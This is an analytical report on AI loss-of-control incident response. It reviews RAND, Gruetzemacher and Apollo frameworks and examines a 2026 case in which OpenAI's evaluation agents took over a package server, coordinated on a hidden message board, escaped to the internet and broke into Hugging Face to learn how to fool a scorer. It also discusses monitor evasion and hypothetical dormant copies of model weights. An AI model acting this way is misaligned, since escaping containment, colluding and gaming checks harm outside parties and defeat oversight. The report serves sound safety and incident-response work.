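People who plan for a loss of control ask what happens if all of this fails. Somani and colleagues, writing for the think tank RAND, define loss of control as situations in which human oversight doesn't adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found gaps at three stages of the response.

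Experts don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most, which leaves a gap in detection. Developers rely on tests before release and monitoring afterwards, but a model may behave differently in a test than it does in use. Escalation plans lack thresholds for declaring an emergency, and the RAND team also wants governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect whistleblowers. The team regards firewalls and malware detection as essential for containment but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment may not work if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

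In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) examines responses only to cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". He offers no response plan for the impossible cases because none would help. He argues that society should instead invest beforehand in resilience, so that regaining control would be possible, even if very costly. His examples include physical switches for quickly shutting down energy infrastructure, and food and medicine supplies that could survive a shutdown. Such supplies matter because leaders are more likely to order a drastic measure if they expect the country to withstand it.

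Where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, the harm comes from interactions between systems or from society's dependence on them. For example, many agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Breaking the connection between the agents stops this, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that can be reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect by default.

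In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to what people do. For these cases he recommends a series of deliberate, escalating measures, each requiring authorisation at a higher level than the last. The authorities would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Both kinds of response have three severity classes.

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalating measures |
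|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restriction of critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the threat |
| 1: major restrictions | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
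| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic damage accepted to prevent something worse |

The top row is the only one a developer can carry out alone. The other two depend on governments, network operators and data centre owners, which a developer cannot command.

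Containment leaves another task, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. If a dormant copy survives, the threat returns when the restrictions are lifted. He imagines a system that splits its weights across consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the emergency measures end. The nightly job on the storage server in the invented case is a smaller example of the same problem.

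Gruetzemacher's framework is weakest where it depends on detection and verification, which it leaves out of its scope. The authorities can't choose between its two columns without judging whether the system is working against them. A Class 2 shutdown requires extremely confident verification, which he concedes may take time. The summer's incidents didn't test the lower rows, because the developers regained control without shutting down any critical infrastructure.

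Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, start with measures that are available now. Their Loss of Control Playbook covers everything from a "deviation" that people contain fairly easily to the extinction of humanity. Because researchers understand so little about which abilities and tendencies inside a model would cause a loss of control, the playbook concentrates on three things outside it:

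- **Deployment context** is the system's intended use and the environment it works in. Policymakers should ask whether the stakes are high, as in military use or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world. Whoever deploys the system should ask whether the task really needs each one.
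- **Permissions** are the authorisations to use those affordances, and should be the minimum for the task.

In the invented case, the developer was testing the agents on software repair and meant them to use only the package server. The password gave them another option that nobody had considered.

Stix and colleagues still want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, because they expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen all three over time. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has or could acquire enough access to cause a loss of control if triggered by misalignment or a plain malfunction. Solving alignment therefore wouldn't remove the danger. The argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate the probability of such a loss of control.

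### Tests that developers mark themselves

Critics of self-assessment care more about who vouches for a plan than about what it contains. Even if everyone involved is honest, passing a test may prove little when the developer writes the scenario, decides when the alert arrives, sets the pass mark and chooses whether to publish the result. For example, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the July agents a day early. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the incident and then judged it against the same incident.

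War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* objects that the companies "retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their scrutiny". An op-ed, The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, blames financial incentives. It argues that a company that slows down looks imprudent because investors have paid for rapid progress, and that the decision to pause stays with the company that loses by pausing. The RAND team likewise found that independent evaluators had done little to validate the developers' detection methods.

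Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes the most practical proposal. It recommends that any organisation that wants to use agents first run a "stand-down drill", in which it orders them to stop and checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The organisation should test the agents working as a team and give them no access to its systems until they pass. It has good reason to make the drill hard, because it is about to trust the agents with its own systems.

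Developers have accepted part of the criticism. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, assess how its agents had behaved, and Anthropic said it was planning a review with METR. But these reviews examine a past incident and require the company's agreement, so they don't test a response plan. Using outsiders would not guarantee a demanding test either, because they know the systems less well than the staff do and a company can limit what they see.

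### Where the views are compatible

Most of the recommendations don't conflict. The permissions in the Loss of Control Playbook are the same access limits that security practitioners ask for, and OpenAI's new network restrictions also follow their advice. OpenAI's planned tool for ending an evaluation when nobody answers a page would be a circuit breaker in Gruetzemacher's sense, within a single company. The Cloud Security Alliance and the RAND team both recommend exercises. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes a guide from NIST, NSA and CISA that covers much of the same ground in ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting. An outside examiner could check any of these measures.

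Practitioners mostly attribute the incidents to the environment, but Anthropic says operational failures were not the only cause of its own. Based on a preliminary investigation, it also blames the models, which may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If Anthropic is right, a better sandbox won't change those tendencies, and the response plan still has to cover the model escaping another way.

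### The questions that divide them

**Is there enough warning?** OpenAI says there were signals more than a day ahead and that it now has the monitoring to catch them. Practitioners tend to agree that better logging would have revealed the agents in time. Loss-of-control planners are less confident, because a more capable system might gain resources before it gives any sign, and some failures could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Tests before release may not give warning either. Anthropic says its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed.

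**Does shutdown work?** Developers are building tools to halt many agents at once, and practitioners propose cutting off agents' credentials and network access so that stopping them doesn't require their cooperation. Both approaches depend on the developer knowing where the agents are and what they have started. If the dormant copies Gruetzemacher describes became possible, they would defeat both approaches.

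Almost everyone recommends exercises, but they disagree about what a pass should show. A developer may reasonably use an exercise to find out whether staff know their roles. Critics want evidence that the plan would hold against a real agent, which requires a test the plan could fail and an examiner who would report the failure. Even then, the result may not last. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns, "You cannot validate these systems once and declare them safe." A pass applies to a particular model in a particular environment, and developers change both often.

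**Would anyone notice a failed assumption?** OpenAI plans to plant tripwires and run automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. The objection in TechRadar is that the agencies' guide names four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A developer could monitor all four layers, still miss an agent using a valid login, and so overestimate how much warning time it would have.

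## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as an unplanned test

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's staff dealt with a real control incident, and for most of that time they didn't know they were in one. Nobody had announced a start or decided beforehand which safeguards to take for granted. What the staff saw and decided is therefore unusually good evidence of how a response works on an ordinary working day, although nearly all of it comes from OpenAI's own account.

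As in the invented case, each agent worked in its own sandbox and got software packages from an internal server. The agents usually had no internet access, but the server could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI meant agents on different tasks to work separately. Some were in training runs for new research models. Others were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most its models could do.

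| Date (2026) | Event | Who is known to have noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server | No one |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | An internal team, at around this date |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the server | No one |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's internal research network | On-call responders, after an alert |
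| 4–5 July | The server fails, and staff discover the takeover | Incident responders and their leaders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations | – |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start new message boards | No one |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, including OpenAI |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems again | OpenAI's security staff, after an alert |
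| 20 July | The two companies' findings match | Both companies |

### Messages between agents in May

The message board began with two badly made tasks. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in a training run a task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note on the server to ask whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own.

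OpenAI assumed that its agents would act separately. Their sandboxes were separate, but the agents used the same server, and OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write to it. Posting a note therefore didn't require a break-in, so a security tool that looks for break-ins had nothing to detect. OpenAI describes no test of this assumption before the training runs began. A simple test would be to have one agent write a file and check whether another can read it.

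Around 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet through the server, a team at OpenAI noticed some disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. This is the earliest known point at which anyone at the company had the relevant facts. OpenAI hasn't said which team it was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whom it told. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that nobody yet understood the broader implications for containment and alignment.

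OpenAI went on to train a new, "highly persistent" model, starting on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to the same server, which still held the earlier messages, and was apparently the one that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

A breach during training can do more lasting damage than the same breach during an evaluation, because training reinforces behaviour that works. When OpenAI later reviewed its agents' reasoning, it found that they had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one of the runs behind the model, more serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during training. Deleting the messages in June would have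 been simple, but by then the model may already have been learning to write new ones.

### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep (a systematic search for open connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

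The monitor had worked, and the assessment was largely correct, though the responders seem to have missed the takeover of the server. The response failed when staff decided what to do. OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the advice, but the most likely one is that the agents were in a hacking evaluation and still appeared to be inside OpenAI's network. If so, the staff were relying on the agents being unable to leave the research environment, whatever they did inside it.

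There is no report that anyone tested that assumption on 27 June, when it had already been false for a month. The team that had seen disallowed internet access in May had evidence against the advice, but there is no sign that the on-call staff had heard about it.

The run continued, and for another week the agents ran commands on the server they controlled while passing credentials and results to one another.

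### The repair of 5 to 7 July

An outage finally brought in the incident responders. The agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands, which together showed that the agents had full control. It had taken nine days to discover this, and it might have taken longer if the agents had used the server less.

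From there OpenAI responded quickly and, by the standards for handling a conventional intruder, competently. It logged the security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server online at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. Staff took the old server offline, kept its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and limited the kinds of request agents could send. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software.

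However, it treated the event as a security bug, which was only part of the problem. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board but did not change the model. The first agents in the data that outside investigators later studied started running at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving each other messages on the new server by a different method. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent started the main board about five hours after others had started a smaller one, without knowing that the smaller one existed. It is hard to attribute two boards started separately within a day to something left over from the old server, but we would expect them if the tendency to create such boards was in the model.

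Before resuming, OpenAI could have tested for this by having staff read the reasoning of the agents that took over the old server, or by running a few of the same agents against the new server and watching them. It does not describe doing either. Its automated monitoring of models' reasoning might have helped with the first check, but it did not cover these evaluations.

Resuming also meant assuming that the repaired service was safe to reuse. There was a little evidence that it was, since OpenAI lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. OpenAI doesn't say who or what made them, or whether anyone noticed at the time. A responder who did notice could have read the failures as proof that the repair was holding, or as a sign that something was still trying to get out.

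At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. The rebuilt server had been online for about 47 hours, and the agents in METR's data had been running for about three hours. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but doesn't say when or how. The agents got past it using previously unknown flaws, so a check for known weaknesses could have found nothing. Having a few capable agents attack the rebuilt server under supervision would have had a better chance of finding the flaws, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do something close to this. OpenAI's published accounts mention no such trial. According to METR, OpenAI started evaluations with at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for days. In effect, those evaluations tested the repair at full scale, where a failure could expose other companies' systems to the agents.

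OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. But an internal team had seen the board in late May, and responders had described it on 27 June.

### From the break-in to the disclosure

Over the next few days, the agents found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these passwords and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems, where they copied credentials and some private data. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. No alert led OpenAI to discover the break-in.

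By the time Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, the attack had already shrunk. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board had stopped running at the same moment, including all of the most important coordinators. METR thinks some external process probably killed them, but doesn't know which. The drop in activity therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI's controls worked, because as far as outsiders can tell, it could have been an accident of scheduling.

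On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The obvious reading was that somebody had sent the agents, and two news reports didn't raise the possibility that nobody had. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company didn't yet know which model was behind the agents, or whether "the attackers" had used a hosted model or one that anyone can download. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still presented the case as a sign that hackers' use of AI was giving way to operations led by AI.

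OpenAI seems to have missed it too. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Its own responders had found twelve days earlier that its agents had taken over an internal server, and OpenAI was still running the same evaluation when it made the enquiry. The enquiry makes sense only if OpenAI assumed those agents were contained. Staff could have checked by searching the research network's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face, but OpenAI doesn't report that they did so at that point.

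The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the answer came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials. It came then only because agents had turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure that week, in activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and taken control of the machine running the package server.

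On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the break-in to its systems, and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI had now identified the source of the intrusion, nine days after it began, and announced this on 21 July while the shutdown was still under way. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, which is fair for July, although a monitor had worked as intended on 27 June.

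In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. It didn't mention the alert of 27 June, or that staff had seen the barrier fail in May and rebuilt part of it in early July. The investigation was only a day or two old, and the people drafting the post may not have known of all three events. But anyone who read it that week would have concluded that a reliable barrier had failed for the first time.

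### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises to review the agents' behaviour. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They also found that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

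The investigators confirmed that nobody had instructed the agents to do this. The ExploitGym prompt told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it took another approach. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began joined in, which is an extreme case of copies failing together.

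METR also corrected OpenAI's July explanation of the attack, which was that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to the test. According to METR, within hours of finding each other the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. A team that had responded to the July explanation by securing the answers would not have addressed the agents' main reason for attacking.

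The investigation offers almost no independent evidence about OpenAI's response. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. They agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The accounts of what staff saw on 27 June and what leaders knew on 5 July therefore come only from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent these details, since they embarrass it, but it may have left out others.

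Even the evidence about the agents' behaviour has weaknesses. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI supplied the data. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

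OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also says that it was wary of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting. The main figures are probably still sound, because the investigators had the contents of the board and could trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI also let them return twice, with more data each time, when they pointed out gaps. For comparison, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry into an incident of this kind could take weeks or months.

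### What a reasonable responder knew

OpenAI published two documents about the incident on 26 August and judged its staff slightly differently in each. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", conceding only that one was possible. In the blog post, it admitted a mistake by writing that the signals "should have" done so.

"Could" is about right for 27 June. The responders saw that agents in a hacking test had begun to hack their surroundings, and models that look for shortcuts are a routine nuisance in this work. Nobody could fairly have expected the on-call staff to foresee a mass break-in at another company two weeks later. Even one of the outside investigators, a specialist who went through the evidence afterwards, titled a personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

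They didn't have to foresee it to investigate further, though, because they had already established that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages and using a package server to reach other systems. Under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, that was at least a near-miss and arguably already a control incident. The natural next step was to find out what else the agents had done to the server. Its list of users would have shown two accounts with administrator powers that agents had created the previous evening. Suspending the run's access to the server during this check would have been much less disruptive than ending the run.

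OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff had handled that spring, or how many had come to nothing. The advice to leave the run alone is easier to excuse if agents set off such alerts every week and staff had always left the runs alone without trouble than if the alerts were rare.

By 5 July "should" is fairer, at least for the decision to resume, because responders now had proof that agents had taken over a server on which much of the research environment depended. The repair itself is still defensible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* shares many practitioners' view that the incident's lessons are old, and on that view it was right to handle 5 July as a security breach.

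On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a group of models that included the internal research model, which had been involved in the June takeover. This was roughly like removing a human intruder and inviting him back two days later to attempt the same task, which companies don't normally do. Asking whether the agents would try again didn't require a theory of how AI models form goals. Whoever approved the restart may not have known about the message board, which makes the decision easier to understand, but the takeover alone was reason enough to run a supervised trial first.

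### Reduced safeguards and the reach of one case

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran under conditions its customers never see, and this limits what the incident can show about released products. The filters were off. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than any product allows, and those agents were more likely to end up on the message board. Many of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

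OpenAI made this measurement itself, using a test it designed after the event. Even if it is accurate, a hundredfold reduction doesn't remove the problem at this scale, since by a crude calculation it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have found each other, and without a message board they would have achieved much less. But one agent was enough to find the exposed Hugging Face passwords.

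The reduced safeguards made the agents more likely to misbehave, but they don't explain why the people who learned of the message board in May and June failed to get the news to the leaders handling the takeover in July. OpenAI also knew the filters were missing, because it had switched them off on purpose. That left isolation as the main means of containing the agents, which made it more important to test the rebuilt server before using it again.

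## Whether there is enough warning time

OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff had time to stop the run but let it continue. Developers make two different assumptions about warnings, and the July incident is relevant to both.

They assume that capability tests will show what a dangerous model could do before it has a chance to do it, preferably months before. They also assume that monitors will show an agent starting something dangerous while staff can still stop it, which may leave only minutes. Either assumption can hold while the other fails. In the invented case, a test might have shown in March that the model was good at using stolen passwords, but the engineer would still have had only forty minutes on the day of the incident.

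### The margin in capability tests

Developers test models only periodically, so a model can become dangerous between tests. Safety frameworks address this partly by limiting the interval. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, for example, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for more efficient methods) or six months' worth of improvements made after training. A framework can also set a warning threshold below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, a test score at which a model might reach the dangerous capability before the next round of tests.

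How far below the danger level the alarm has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Say that a model is dangerous at a score of *D*, that the alert threshold is *A*, and that scores rise by *g* points a month. The developer tests every *T* months and needs *R* months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, the model passes *A* just after a test. The developer finds out *T* months later and has the safeguards ready *R* months after that, so the margin is large enough only if

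**D − A ≥ g × (T + R)**

If scores rise by 2 points a month, tests run every three months and safeguards take two months, the margin has to be 10 points. If progress then doubles to 4 points a month, the model covers those 10 points in two and a half months and becomes dangerous before the next test. A developer chooses the time between tests (*T*) and has some influence over how long safeguards take (*R*), but it has to estimate the rate of progress (*g*) from earlier models.

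OpenAI first treated a model as reaching its "High" threshold for hacking ability on 5 February 2026. Babu (2025), in *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk*, had reported the company's warning of this eight weeks earlier. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI placed its Astra model at that level on 1 September, 208 days after the first High model.

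OpenAI had less notice of Critical capabilities than those dates suggest. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule them out. OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, so some of that work was already under way without them. The company had six months from the first High model to prepare for a Critical one, so either the controls take longer than that to build or it did not start early enough.

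OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting another 25 days for the firmer finding. It also had enough time to strengthen Astra's safeguards before release. But the warning time helped OpenAI's customers more than it helped protect the company's own network. The tests could only detect abilities Astra already had, so they don't show when it first acquired them.

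### Models already in use inside the company

A check before release gives no warning about a model that staff are already using. Astra was one such model, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face is an even clearer example. OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and that the company never intended to release, so a rule requiring a test before release would never have applied to it.

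Testing the model earlier wouldn't have removed the problem either, because the agents broke out during a capability test. ExploitGym was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and OpenAI learned part of that from what they did to Hugging Face. In a similar but much smaller incident, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during one of its evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The sandbox for such a test has to hold a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet, so any advance warning has to come from other sources, such as the results of weaker models or a cautious forecast.

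A test score may also not reveal an important change in a model's behavior. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes one that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit a piece of code. Earlier models had given up. A test that allows only a few minutes for each task would probably not have revealed the newer model's greater persistence.

One remedy is to assess internal models on a regular schedule, whether or not a release is planned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very robust. It expected this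 to change substantially within months.

METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026, at least six months after the first. OpenAI went from its first High model to a possible Critical one in about the same amount of time. The pilot was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, but it did cover the models that a release test leaves out.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

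If tests can't give reliable notice, more depends on the monitors. In the system OpenAI introduced in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a fragment of text). They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of having "surfaced" concerning activity. Staff paged about a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the run.

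CPO Magazine reads the two periods as running one after the other, which is the natural reading. With an automatic system that can stop a run within 35 seconds, the total is

**30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes**

Staff could be quicker, since both periods are upper limits and the people paged may end an experiment at once. They could also be slower, because the first limit is only a target. More importantly, neither limit covers the delay between the agent's activity and the monitoring system surfacing it, which may be long.

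An agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A 61-minute response would have used only about a thirteenth of that time, but it would have been too slow to prevent some of the other harms that day. The table takes events from OpenAI's timeline and assumes that the monitor flags each one immediately and that staff take the full 61 minutes to respond.

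| Event that starts the clock (11 July, UTC) | Latest pause | Next harm |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12: an agent prepares a file designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal its settings | 04:13 | 04:38: the server reveals them |
| 04:38: the server reveals them | 05:39 | 05:04: agents have posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board |
| 16:07: an agent runs its first command on a server | 17:08 | 17:58: agents have collected more cloud credentials |

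In the middle row, the pause comes 35 minutes too late. The agents took 26 minutes to pass on the stolen credentials, less than OpenAI allows for the first alert. In the top row, the pause comes 25 minutes early, but only if the monitor reacts when the agents prepare a file. That would be hard in an evaluation where the agents' job is to prepare attacks, because the only suspicious thing about this attack was its target.

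The real delay was far longer. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came at 12:03 on 19 July, 188 hours (7 days and 20 hours) after the first command, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The August rules would have cut the response time after the alert to about one hour, reducing the total delay from about 193 hours to 189. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days.

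### When the alert comes in time

Faster detection alone would not have been enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff who traced the 27 June alert decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. The August rule would have required them to pause the run, because the port sweep was real and they could hardly have shown that the alert was false.

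That assumes the rule would have applied. It covers likely violations of a critical boundary, and in June the agents still seemed to be inside OpenAI's research network. Staff who thought the matter minor could have rated it less severe, and then they would have had no deadline for stopping. The rule removes much of their discretion over whether to pause, but a person or an automated system still has to judge how serious the event is.

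An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It got round the network restrictions through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives the times from OpenAI's own account. The monitoring system detected the access after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

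Detection took a small part of that time. If the 30-minute rule applied from the start of the review, staff should have paused the run about 48 minutes after the access. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening. It also found similar cases that the monitoring system had rated less severe than expected. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking had been mistaken for a failure to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services.

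This agent seems to have caused little harm. But although the breach reached human review in 18 minutes, which is about as fast as anyone could hope for, most of the delay came after that.

### The claim of a day's notice

If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the July breach, the company has largely solved the detection half of the problem.

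OpenAI makes its claim about paging in one sentence and doesn't explain the basis for it. It gives slightly more detail about two related claims. In preliminary experiments, a system that reviews agents' risky actions before they take effect would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI also cites "retrospective testing" for its belief that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. The claim about paging may rest on a similar replay of old transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't say which action would have triggered the page, or how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged.

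The phrase "more than a day before" is also imprecise. By OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's server first revealed its settings early on 11 July. A page sent 24 hours earlier would have come about 52 hours after the agents reached the internet, not immediately. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports a Hugging Face analysis that dates the hacking from 9 July. By that date, the page would have been needed on 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet.

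At least one alert would probably have come early. OpenAI found the agents "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer, and METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor had a 5% chance of catching each of 50 agents, independently of the others, its chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The true figure would be lower because copies of one model are not independent, but a monitor would still have had many opportunities.

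The same numbers also produce false alarms. The evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would receive 20 false pages, each with a 30-minute deadline. After dismissing 19 of them, staff may not examine the next one carefully. The claim is only that a page would go out, and the June responders had also been alerted.

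Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have checked the claim. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not aim to confirm the report's claims. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of attempts to find weaknesses in the monitoring, but it covers the system as it stood on and before 21 July, not the expanded one. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings" but does not say whether this claim was one of them.

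The September incident is better evidence than the July claim, because OpenAI could not have adjusted the monitoring to it beforehand. The system found that breach in 15 minutes, which counts in OpenAI's favour, though it rated similar breaches as less serious than they were. An outsider could test the July claim directly by mixing the old transcripts with many ordinary ones, running them all through the current monitor, and recording when it sent the first page and how many false pages it sent.

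### How long other incidents went unnoticed

The time to detection runs from the agent's action to when the developer notices it, and it determines whether a response can prevent harm. The time to disclosure runs from detection to a public statement, and it affects how soon others can protect themselves or learn from the case. The two are easy to confuse, but slow disclosure doesn't imply a slow response, since a company that takes three months to publish may have stopped the agent in ten minutes.

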